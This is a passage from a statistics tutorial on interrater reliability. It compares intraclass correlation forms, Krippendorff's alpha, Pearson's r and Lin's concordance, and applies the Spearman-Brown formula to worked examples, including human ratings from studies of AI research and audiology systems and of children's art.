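| Offset table (k = 2) | 0.818 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 1 |
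| Scatter table (k = 2) | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.889 |
| Shrout and Fleiss's example (k = 4) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

### Absolute agreement and consistency

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement because it counts offsets between raters as error, while ICC(3,1) ignores those offsets and measures consistency. The offset pair and the scatter pair both score 0.833 on ICC(2,1), but on ICC(3,1) the offset pair scores 1 and the scatter pair scores 0.80.

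The offsets are much larger in Shrout and Fleiss's example, where one rater's average is 7.67 and another's is 2.5. The item variance is 2.56, the rater variance 5.24 and the residual variance 1.02. Differences in severity between raters therefore account for 59% of the variance, and differences between items for only 29%, so ICC(2,1) is 0.29. Without the rater variance, the items' share rises to 2.56/3.58, or 0.71. These raters order the items quite similarly, but a reader can't tell much about an item from a single score of 6 without knowing who gave it.

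The right version of the intraclass correlation depends on how the scores will be used. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, gives two examples. In one, raters judge whether trainee clinicians communicate well enough with patients about future care. Trainees have to reach a fixed standard, so the researchers need absolute agreement. In the other, researchers rate how emotionally distant children seem from their teachers in drawings of the two together, then use the ratings to predict the children's behaviour. Only the differences between children matter, so consistency is enough.

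In the scatter table, ICC(2,1) is higher than ICC(3,1), although it counts more error and should therefore be lower. This happens because the two raters have exactly the same average. Random error alone would normally make their averages differ slightly, so the formula estimates a rater variance of −0.1. A variance can't be negative, and setting it to zero lowers ICC(2,1) to 0.80, the same as ICC(3,1).

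ICC(1,1) is also lower than ICC(2,1) in the offset table and in Shrout and Fleiss's example, although both forms count offsets as error. When each item has its own raters, differences in severity spread out the item averages, and the ICC(1,1) formula subtracts MSW from MSR to remove this extra spread. When the same raters score everything, each item average contains the same offsets, which add no spread, so the formula subtracts too much. Liljequist and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use ICC(1,1) when the same raters with different offsets rate every item, because it then estimates neither agreement nor consistency.

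### Are the raters a sample?

Shrout and Fleiss's labels combine two decisions, whether the raters are a random sample or a fixed set and whether to measure absolute agreement or consistency. ICC(2,1) is for absolute agreement with a random sample of raters, and ICC(3,1) is for consistency with a fixed set. In 1996 Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong separated the two decisions, which increased the number of forms to ten. They wrote ICC(A,1) for agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) points out that the formulas for agreement and consistency are each the same whether the raters are a sample or a fixed set. Only the conclusion changes, since results for a fixed set of raters don't extend to other raters.

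Researchers who choose ICC(3,1) because a small permanent team did the rating can easily miss that this form also ignores offsets between raters, which usually makes the coefficient higher.

ten Hove and colleagues go further and argue that raters should seldom, if ever, count as fixed. A research team could nearly always have hired other assistants, and even the judges of the US Supreme Court are replaced from time to time. An ICC is meant to generalise from a sample of raters to a population, and they ask what it would generalise to if the sample were already the whole population. Their argument seems right for nearly all rating studies, and it leaves agreement or consistency as the choice that affects the number.

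Koo and Li want researchers to select one form of the coefficient in advance, based on the study's design, while Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three single-rating forms and comparing them. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters have no important offsets. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, researchers should report both. The comparison is a useful check, but it also lets a researcher report only the highest value, so it is safer to decide beforehand which form will answer the question.

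### From one rating to an average

Averaging makes ratings more reliable by a predictable amount. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910:

reliability of the average of k ratings = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is single-rater reliability. To derive the formula, set the total variance of one rating to 1, so that the item variance is ρ and the error variance is 1 − ρ. When we average k ratings of an item, its item effect stays the same, because it is part of every rating. The errors partly cancel. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is k(1 − ρ), and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves (1 − ρ)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

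ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Single-rater reliability | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 4 |

The middle row fits the creativity ratings described earlier. Each extra rater adds less reliability than the one before. At a single-rater reliability of 0.25, going from one rater to five adds 0.38, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.10.

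Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to check whether a program can judge similarity of meaning. In the original data, 13 people rated each pair from 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the average of 13.

Wong and Paritosh then paid online workers to rate all the pairs again in two separate rounds, with 13 new ratings per pair in each. They measured the reliability of an average directly by comparing the averages from the two rounds. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. They also estimated single-rater reliability from only two ratings per pair and put it into the Spearman-Brown formula, and the predictions closely matched the measured values for up to 13 raters. A small pilot study can therefore show how many raters a larger one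 will need.

The formula depends on the errors being independent. Ten Hove and colleagues warn against calculating an ICC from scores that raters have discussed and adjusted together, because those scores no longer show how well raters would agree if they worked separately. If several raters copy one confident colleague, their scores add little information, but the formula still counts each score as a separate opinion.

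### Which reliability a paper reports

Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers who publish averaged labels often report only the reliability of single ratings, which makes their data look worse than they are. They recommend reporting the reliability of the averages as well. Single-rater reliability describes the rating process, including how clear the instructions were, while the reliability of the averages describes the labels that other people will use. Reporting both would also answer any readers who feel that adding raters hides a poor process.

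The gap can be very wide. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used a program to score how far the wording of 4.5 million tweets and 59,170 parliamentary speeches by German politicians drew on evidence or on intuition. To check the program against human judgment, they recruited 284 German speakers to rate short passages from parliamentary speeches for both qualities on a five-point scale. They excluded 32 people who failed an attention check.

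| Quality | Single rating, ICC(1,1) | 95% interval | Average, ICC(1,k) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.14 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.62 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Intuition | 0.16 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.65 | 0.57–0.72 |

As with the creativity ratings, either figure alone would mislead a reader. Saleth and colleagues report both and explain that they chose the form for different raters because each person rated only 20 of the 1,300 passages.

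An averaged ICC is also hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings went into the average. The study's statistical tables show that the 0.62 comes from 198 passages with ten ratings each, but the plan was to collect ten ratings for only 300 passages and five for the other 1,000. With five ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.45 for evidence and 0.48 for intuition, so the published figures are too high for most labels. The actual numbers of ratings may have been lower still, since the plan required 8,000 ratings and 252 people rating 20 passages each produce 5,040.

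The researchers labelled a passage "evidence-based" by a majority vote of its raters. An averaged ICC describes the reliability of an average rating, not of a majority vote, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no formula for calculating a majority vote's reliability from that of single ratings.

Saleth and colleagues also calculated the other two single-rating forms for evidence, and all three came to 0.139. Under Liljequist and colleagues' rule, this would suggest that the raters had no important offsets, but the comparison can't detect offsets in this table. Nobody rated more than 20 passages, so each column must have mixed many people's scores, which would have spread any differences in severity across all the columns.

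*Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), a paper on their use in health research, notes that many studies say too little about which ICC they calculated. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which describes recordings of acted emotions, reports an ICC of 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the listeners' average. Reporting both is good practice, because the 0.99 mainly reflects the large number of listeners. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 30 listeners would raise the ICC from 0.751 to 0.99.

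### Confidence intervals

An ICC is an estimate from a sample of items, and usually from a sample of raters too. For the form with different raters per item, the confidence interval comes from the ratio MSR/MSW, whose sampling distribution is known if the item effects and errors are normally distributed. In the scatter table the ratio is 4.5/0.4 = 11.25, and the 95% interval for ICC(1,1) runs from 0.21 to 0.98. With only five items and two raters, the table illustrates the formulas but provides almost no information about how reliable the raters are.

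Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. In their example with 30 items and three raters, an ICC of 0.932 has a confidence interval from 0.879 to 0.965. They advise readers to judge reliability by the interval instead of the single value, regardless of which labels, such as "good" or "excellent", are used. The number of raters matters especially for absolute agreement, which depends on how much raters in general differ in severity. A study with two raters has only one difference from which to estimate this.

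For a fixed total number of ratings, AgreeStat recommends about five raters. With 140 ratings, five raters and 28 items give a narrower interval than ten raters and 14 items. Five is a reasonable default, but the best number depends on the reliability, ρ. Under a standard large-sample approximation for ICC(1,1), the best number is about 1 + 1/ρ, which is five raters when ρ is 0.25 and eight when it is 0.14.

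When ρ comes from the same ratings, you can get the interval for an average by putting the ends of the interval for ρ into the Spearman-Brown formula. For evidence in German, those ends are 0.10 and 0.18, and with k = 10 the formula gives 0.53 and 0.69, matching the published interval for the average. Extra raters make the labels more reliable, but they don't remove the uncertainty about how reliable a single rater is.

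### Unequal numbers of raters

When some items have more ratings than others, there is no single k for the formulas. Ten Hove and colleagues use the harmonic mean of k, which is the number of items divided by the sum of 1/k over all items. It is lower than the ordinary average because it gives more weight to items with few ratings. Those items contribute more error, since the error variance of an item's label is proportional to 1/k.

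In one of their examples, a study of how parents encourage children to push their limits, four raters scored about 20% of the parents and one rater scored each of the others. The ordinary average is 1.6 raters per parent, but the harmonic mean is 1/(0.2/4 + 0.8/1) = 1.18. If single-rater reliability were 0.50, the four-rater averages would have a reliability of 0.80, but the scores as a whole would have a reliability of only 0.54. For the German passages, the planned numbers of ratings have a harmonic mean of 5.65, which gives 0.48 for evidence instead of 0.62.

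Raters' offsets can change the order of the items only if different people rate them, so it also matters whether the items share raters. If each item has its own raters, consistency equals absolute agreement. If the raters partly overlap, consistency lies between its value for fully shared raters and absolute agreement. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, an average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.91 for ranking if the same four people rate every item, but 0.62 if four new people rate each item.

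Missing ratings also cause a practical problem, because the standard calculation for raters who score many items needs a complete table. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2018) reports that a widely used R package drops every item with a missing rating when it calculates an ICC. Something similar may explain why only 198 German passages entered the calculation. If every item lacked a rating from at least one rater, this method would leave no data.

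*How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) uses a simulation study to compare three ways of estimating the variances from tables with planned gaps. The best was maximum likelihood estimation of a random-effects model, which finds the item, rater and residual variances that make all the available ratings most probable. The researchers obtained the confidence intervals by simulation and have published code for the whole procedure.

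In their guidelines, ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to publish these variances along with the ICC so that readers can calculate whichever version they need. Someone planning to have two new people rate each item could use the variances in Shrout and Fleiss's example to calculate that the average ratings would have a reliability of 2.56/(2.56 + (5.24 + 1.02)/2) = 0.45, a figure that none of the six published ICCs gives directly.

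## Pearson's correlation, and the three coefficients on the same ratings

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 whenever you can turn one rater's scores into the other's by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. Two raters can therefore have a perfect correlation without ever giving the same score. The formula is:

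r = sAB / (sA × sB)

Here sA and sB are the standard deviations of the two raters' scores, the square roots of their variances. The covariance, sAB, measures how much the two raters' scores vary together around their own averages. To calculate it, we multiply A's deviation from A's average by B's deviation from B's average for each item, add up the products, and divide by n − 1, where n is the number of items.

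In the offset table, A's deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. B's are the same because they are measured from B's own, higher average. The covariance is 10/4 = 2.5, both variances are 2.5, and r is 1. In the scatter table, B's deviations are −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1, so the covariance is 8/4 = 2 and r is 2/2.5 = 0.80.

Pearson's r is therefore much higher for the offset pair than for the scatter pair (1 versus 0.80), while Krippendorff's alpha is slightly lower (0.80 versus 0.82). Calculating r involves subtracting each rater's average from their scores, which removes the offset. Alpha is calculated from the raw scores, so the offset counts as disagreement on every item.

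Dividing by the standard deviations also makes r insensitive to how widely each rater spreads the scores. For example, in a third pair of ratings, which we can call the stretch table, A gives five items 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6, and B gives them 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Both average 4, but B's scores lie only half as far from that average as A's.

| Coefficient | Offset table | Scatter table | Stretch table |
|---|---|---|---|
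| Pearson's r | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ICC(1,1) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Interval alpha | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Alpha and each of the three forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC) have the same value for the scatter table as for the stretch table. Only r shows that the pair of raters in the stretch table agree perfectly about the order and relative spacing of the items.

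The last row is a coefficient that the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989:

concordance = 2sAB / (sA² + sB² + (mA − mB)²)

Here mA and mB are the two raters' averages, and Lin divides the variances and the covariance by n instead of n − 1. His coefficient equals r multiplied by a factor that is 1 only when the raters have the same average and the same spread. The coefficient is 0.80 in all three tables, but in the scatter table r is 0.80 and the factor is 1, while in the other two r is 1 and the factor is 0.80. Readers can't tell from the coefficient alone whether rescaling the scores would fix the disagreement, but they can if a researcher also reports r and the factor.

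### More than two raters

Pearson's r compares only two sets of ratings at a time. With more than two raters, researchers usually average r over all pairs of raters, correlate each rater's scores with the average of the others, or split the raters into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. These methods give very different numbers. The table below shows the expected values for 12 equally good raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.25, as in the creativity ratings described earlier.

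| Method | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Average over the 66 pairs of raters | 0.25 |
| One rater against the average of the other 11 | 0.44 |
| One rater against the average of all 12 | 0.56 |
| Average of six raters against the average of the other six | 0.67 |
| The same, adjusted to 12 raters with the Spearman-Brown formula | 0.80 |

A reader who sees "inter-rater correlation = 0.67" needs to know the method to tell whether the raters are good or there are just many of them. The third row is a mistake because each rater's score is part of the average it is compared with. Comparing each rater with the average of the others helps find anyone who misread the instructions, since that person's correlation will be near zero or negative. Split halves estimate the reliability of the averages. Twelve raters can be split into two halves in 462 ways, so it is best to average the result over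 many random splits.

### Why interval alpha is almost an intraclass correlation

Alpha and the ICC come from different traditions, but on a complete table the interval version of alpha nearly equals ICC(1,1). This is because the average squared difference between two scores in any set is twice the set's variance. For example, the scores 1 and 3 have a squared difference of 4 and a variance of 2.

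Apply this to the ratings of each item, and the observed disagreement, Do, is 2 × MSW, where MSW is the within-item mean square from the previous section. Apply it to all the ratings in the table at once, and the expected disagreement, De, is 2 × MST. MST is the sum of squared deviations from the overall mean, divided by the number of ratings minus 1. The twos cancel:

alpha = 1 − MSW / MST

In the offset table, MSW is 0.5 and MST is 22.5/9 = 2.5, so alpha is 0.80, as before.

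With n items and k raters, the total sum of squares is (n − 1)MSR + n(k − 1)MSW, where MSR is the mean square for items. When n is large, dividing this by nk − 1 gives almost exactly (MSR + (k − 1)MSW)/k. Putting that in place of MST gives:

alpha ≈ (MSR − MSW) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSW) = ICC(1,1)

When the coefficients are positive, interval alpha is lower than ICC(1,1) by at most about 1/(4n). The gap is about 0.02 with five items in the tables above, and under 0.003 with 100 items. The two are effectively the same measurement, so a paper that reports both can't use one to confirm the other.

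Like ICC(1,1), alpha is too low when the same raters score every item but differ in severity. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, alpha is 0.15 and ICC(1,1) is 0.17. Two ratings of the same item always come from different people, so they differ partly because of severity. Two ratings drawn from the whole table come from the same person 5 times in 23, and severity adds no difference to those pairs. Severity therefore adds more to observed disagreement than to expected disagreement. The effect shrinks as the number of raters grows, but many studies have only two or three.

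### When the coefficients match and when they part

If raters have the same average and spread, all three coefficients match apart from small-sample effects. If the scatter table's pattern continued over hundreds of items, alpha and every single-rating form of the ICC would settle at 0.80, the same as r. The coefficients are also nearly identical for KidsArtBench, a set of expert-rated children's artworks that the next section discusses. Differences between raters' averages lower alpha and the agreement forms of the ICC, but not ICC(3,1) or r. Differences between their spreads lower every coefficient except r.

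De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, worked out how large these gaps can be for two raters. They didn't include alpha, but they did include its close relative, quadratic kappa. This version of Cohen's kappa weights each disagreement by its squared size, and it equals Lin's coefficient when the categories are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If c is the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller, and d is the difference between the raters' averages, the gaps are:

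r − ICC(3,1) = r × (c − 1)² / (1 + c²)

ICC(3,1) − quadratic kappa ≈ ICC(3,1) × d² / (sA² + sB² + d²)

When one rater's spread is 1.4 times the other's, r exceeds ICC(3,1) by at most 0.05. When it is twice the other's, as in the stretch table, the gap can reach 0.20. If both raters have a variance of 1, an offset of half a point lowers quadratic kappa by up to 0.11. Both gaps are proportional to r, so the choice of coefficient matters most when raters agree well.

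De Raadt and colleagues also simulated pairs of raters who sorted 200 items into five categories, with 10,000 simulations under each of eight conditions. They counted two coefficients as matching, or leading to the same conclusion, if they differed by no more than 0.10. Pearson's r and ICC(3,1) matched in all 80,000 runs. Quadratic kappa and r always matched when the raters had equal averages. They matched in 92% of runs when agreement was high, the raters' spreads were equal and their averages differed by half a standard deviation.

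These results offer limited reassurance because the simulated raters had similar spreads. The largest ratio of spreads was 1.44, and at the correlations used, the formula above already limits the gap to about 0.05 for that ratio. A tolerance of 0.10 is also generous, since it counts 0.60 and 0.70 as the same result. De Raadt and colleagues also analysed real ratings, which include some much less similar pairs of raters. Seven pathologists had classified 118 tissue samples from 1 (negative) to 5 (invasive carcinoma), and pairs of observers had scored teachers on 35 aspects of their teaching from 1 to 4.

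| Pair of raters | Averages | Standard deviations | Quadratic kappa | ICC(3,1) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists 2 and 7 | 2.55 and 2.35 | 0.99 and 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Pathologists 5 and 6 | 2.65 and 1.76 | 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Observers of teacher 6 | 2.97 and 2.97 | 0.30 and 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The middle row is a real offset table, and the bottom row is a real stretch table, in which one observer gave nearly everything a 3. De Raadt and colleagues recommend r for ordered categories when larger disagreements should count for more, partly because its use is largely unchallenged and all statistical software offers it. This does no harm for most of their pairs, but it seems poor advice for pathologists 5 and 6, because r doesn't show that one of them rates the same tissue almost a full category more severe than the other does. On this scale,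 2 is abnormal growth and 3 is carcinoma in situ.

With more than two raters, the three coefficients usually fall in the same order. Ten Hove and colleagues' 2018 comparison of 20 coefficients used two small artificial datasets that suit all three. In one, four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, and in the other, three raters scored the anxiety of 20 people.

| Ratings | Interval alpha | ICC, consistency | Average r over pairs |
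|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Anxiety | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

For credibility, r is more than twice alpha. But all the values are low, so a single rater's score is not a good guide to either quality, whichever coefficient is used.

### An AI data scientist: averaging mistaken for offsets

Two coefficients can differ because one describes a single rating and the other an average of several. Researchers often conclude from a gap between coefficients that their raters used the scale differently but agreed on the ranking, which can be wrong in this case.

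*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI system that looks for signs of disease in data from smartwatches and similar devices and drafts research reports about them. Experts scored reports from this system and its rivals on seven qualities, such as soundness and novelty, without knowing which system wrote each report. Alpha was 0.443 overall and ranged from 0.349 for reproducibility to 0.579 for acknowledging limitations. ICC(3,k) was 0.888.

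Kim and colleagues explain that alpha is lower when reviewers differ in severity, while ICC(3,k) is unaffected by those differences. They conclude that the reviewers differed in calibration but agreed strongly on which systems were better. However, ICC(3,k) also measures the reliability of an average, and averaging raises reliability even when all reviewers are equally severe.

Fifteen experts took part, but not all of them scored every report. The reliability analysis covered 21 sessions, with nine on one dataset, four on another and eight on the third. Each report therefore had between four and nine scores, seven on average. In the table, we apply the Spearman-Brown formula to 0.443 to estimate how much of the gap averaging explains.

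| Scores averaged | Predicted reliability | Share of the gap between 0.443 and 0.888 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.85 | 91% |
| 9 | 0.88 | 98% |
| 15 | 0.92 | more than all of it |

Averaging therefore explains most of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it. Two other figures from the study support this. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, was 0.503, where 1 means identical rankings. The average rank correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.646. Severity affects neither measure, so if it were the main problem, both should have been close to 0.888. The pairwise figure is unreliable, though, because most pairs had only about four reports in common, and two people who rank four items at random will produce the same order one time in 24.

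In the same study, 12 clinicians rated 17 candidate biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease. For these ratings, Kim and colleagues also published ICC(3,1), the consistency of a single clinician, so we can separate the two effects. Going from alpha to ICC(3,1) removes the offsets, and going from ICC(3,1) to ICC(3,k) adds the averaging.

| Quality rated | Alpha | ICC(3,1) | ICC(3,k) | Gain from ignoring offsets | Gain from averaging |
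|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Validity | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Added value | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Confidence to act | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Average of all seven qualities | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Offsets account for about a tenth of the gap. Kim and colleagues again attribute the gap to clinicians using the scale differently but ranking the candidates similarly. However, a single clinician's ranking was barely more reliable than that clinician's absolute scores, so the researchers were right to base their analysis on the panel's averages.

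### An AI audiologist: raters who really do use the scale differently

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where the usual explanation is correct. In each of 58 cases, an AI system and a practising audiologist held separate text consultations with the same simulated patient. Two of four blinded raters scored each of the 116 consultations. Some of the raters had also supplied consultations, but nobody rated their own.

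ICC(2,1) was between 0.53 and 0.57 for the main scores, while r between pairs of raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.92. Differences in the raters' average scores on a five-point scale explain the gap. Averaging across raters can't explain it, because both coefficients describe single raters.

| Rater | AI consultations | Human consultations | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 1.19 |
| R2 | 4.01 | 3.37 | 0.64 |
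| R3 | 4.77 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| R4 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 1.38 |

R4 scored both kinds of consultation more than a point lower than R1 did, which is an offset. R3 scored the AI higher than R2 did and the humans lower, which is a stretch of the scale. Neither affects Pearson's r, but both count as error in ICC(2,1). Some of these differences may come from the cases, since the raters saw different ones and R3 scored only consultations in Chinese.

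The way raters used the scale didn't undermine the main finding, because each rater scored both kinds of consultation. All four rated the AI higher on average, and its overall lead of 1.35 points stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 when Li and colleagues left out any one rater. The comparison between languages is much less secure. The AI's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but without R3 the Chinese figure falls to about 1.3, which halves the difference between the languages. Li and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether R3 was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more.

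### Should researchers ask for agreement or correlation?

In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), Jacopo Amidei, Paul Piwek and Alistair Willis found that most human evaluations of computer-generated text fail the usual standards for agreement. They attributed this to differences in how people use and understand language that instructions can't remove. They proposed reporting correlation alongside agreement, so that researchers don't discard ratings that rank texts consistently.

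Krippendorff and others who insist on agreement reply that a correlation doesn't show whether raters are interchangeable, that is, whether a score of 4 means the same whoever gives it.

The audiologist ratings show that both sides can be right about the same data. All four raters agree on whether the AI or the humans did better. But a clinic that required the AI's consultations to average at least 4 out of 5 would adopt it based on ratings from R1, R2 or R3 and reject it based on R4's. Correlation or consistency is suitable for comparing systems, and absolute agreement for applying a fixed cut-off.

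Correlation is suitable for rankings only if every rater scores every system, or at least a balanced share of each. The comparison between languages did not meet this condition. The raters also need similar spreads if researchers average their raw scores, because a rater with a wide spread has more influence on the average. Leaving out R3 reduced the AI's lead, and leaving out R2 increased it. ICC(3,1) is therefore a better guide than r to the consistency of raw scores, while r is suitable if researchers first rescale each rater's scores to a common mean and spread.

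Correlation, Amidei and colleagues' remedy, allows for raters using the scale differently, but it will still be low if they disagree about which texts are good. Among the 12 clinicians, for example, ignoring offsets raised the average coefficient only from 0.44 to 0.48.

### What counts as low?

Many papers call an alpha below 0.667 unacceptable and one above 0.8 reliable. Krippendorff took these cut-offs from a 1969 study of violence on television that he had worked on. The team decided to report only variables with a reliability above 0.8, and to draw at most tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. He later suggested in a textbook that others might follow the same rule. The rule was sensible for one project, but nobody had calculated how much harm a lower value would do.

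Other researchers have labeled ranges of values with words. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published the best-known scale in 1977, for kappa, and admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Domenic Cicchetti proposed a different scale for clinical tests in 1994, and Koo and Li proposed another for the ICC in the guideline described earlier. The same value can have different labels on different scales.

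| Value | Krippendorff | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | too low to use | moderate | fair | poor |
| 0.62 | too low to use | substantial | good | moderate |
| 0.78 | tentative conclusions only | substantial | excellent | good |

Since interval alpha and ICC(1,1) are nearly the same number, a researcher with a result of 0.62 can report it as an alpha that falls short or as a "good" ICC. For the testimony ratings, ten Hove and colleagues found that Landis and Koch's labels ranged from "slight" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient. They question whether a scale designed for kappa applies to coefficients that measure something else. Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta go further and argue that no cut-off can guarantee usable labels, for reasons a later section explains.

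Even with one coefficient and one scale, a fixed cut-off is unfair to raters whose items are similar. Similar items lower reliability however careful the raters are, as with the recommended biomedical papers described earlier. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose the error variance is 0.5, a typical error of about 0.7 points. If the item variance is 1, reliability is 1/1.5 = 0.67, which just meets Krippendorff's lower cut-off. If the same raters judge more uniform items with a variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, far below that cut-off, although the typical error in each score is the same.

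The testimonies seem to be an extreme case. Their highest coefficient was Finn's, at 0.92, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected if scores were spread evenly over the whole scale. On a six-point scale, a value of 0.92 implies a typical error of only about half a point once offsets are removed. The consistency ICC of 0.16 then implies that the testimonies typically differed from each other by even less, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the raters had almost no differences to detect even though they were fairly precise.

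The low coefficients for rare labels described earlier are another case of range restriction. In the audiologist study, raters judged whether a consultation recommended appropriate follow-up. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 83% to 100% of the time, but ICC(2,1) was only 0.33 because raters answered "yes" in 99% of ratings of the AI and 80% of ratings of the humans. Li and colleagues advise reading raw agreement alongside the ICC for such questions.

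A wide range of items can instead make raters look better than they would on a narrower task. The average ratings of the AI's and the humans' consultations, 116 in all, are 1.35 points apart. From the published averages, spreads and ICC(2,1) of 0.57, we can estimate that the item variance was about 0.54 and the error variance about 0.41. The difference between the AI and the humans accounts for about 0.45 of the item variance, leaving only 0.09 for differences between consultations of the same kind. Single-rater reliability within a group would therefore average roughly 0.09/(0.09 + 0.41), or 0.18. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that raters made similar errors on both groups. It suggests that the raters could easily distinguish the AI's consultations from the humans' by quality, which was the purpose of the study, but that their scores would be a poor basis for choosing the best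 of the 17 human audiologists.

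## Why raters agree more on visible attributes than on inferred ones

Raters usually agree more on visible attributes than on inferred ones, even when the same people score the same items on the same scale. A visible attribute is one that raters can observe directly in the item, such as the range of colours in a drawing. An inferred attribute is one they have to judge from what they observe, such as how much imagination went into the drawing. Content analysts similarly distinguish manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, from latent content, which a reader has to interpret.

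### Art teachers and children's drawings

*KidsArtBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can assess children's art. It uses 1,046 artworks by children aged 5 to 15, mostly from schools in eastern China. Twelve art educators, each with more than five years' experience, scored the artworks from 1 to 5 on nine attributes. They had first spent an average of 24 hours in calibration, learning to apply the scale the same way. At least two educators scored each artwork independently. A senior expert then settled their differences, consulting them where necessary, and set the final label.

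The table gives the agreement between two teachers' independent scores, followed by the agreement of each teacher with the final label.

| Attribute | r | ICC | Alpha | Alpha, first teacher and label | Alpha, second teacher and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour richness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Colour contrast | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Realism | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
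| Picture organisation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Line texture | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Line combination | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Transformation | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Deformation | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Imagination | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The teachers agreed most on colour and least on imagination, deformation and transformation. Deformation here means deliberately distorting reality to convey a message or emotion, and transformation means turning something familiar into something new. Pearson's r and the ICC are nearly identical throughout, so differences in severity or spread between the two sets of scores don't explain the gap in agreement.

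For the two colour attributes, alpha between two independent teachers is 0.75 and 0.71. Ye and colleagues also report values of 0.83–0.86 in the last two columns, but these compare each teacher with a label that the senior expert based partly on the teachers' own scores, so they overstate how well independent raters agree. Comparison with the label raises alpha even more for the inferred attributes, roughly doubling it for imagination.

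For all nine attributes, the correlation between the two teachers' scores is within 0.03 of the product of their separate correlations with the label. For colour richness, each teacher's correlation with the label is 0.87, and 0.87 × 0.87 is 0.76, which matches the correlation between the teachers. For imagination, 0.50 × 0.49 is 0.24, and the measured correlation is 0.22. We would expect this if the two teachers departed from the label independently of each other. That would explain why the label makes such a difference, since a comparison with the label includes one teacher's departures and a comparison between teachers includes both.

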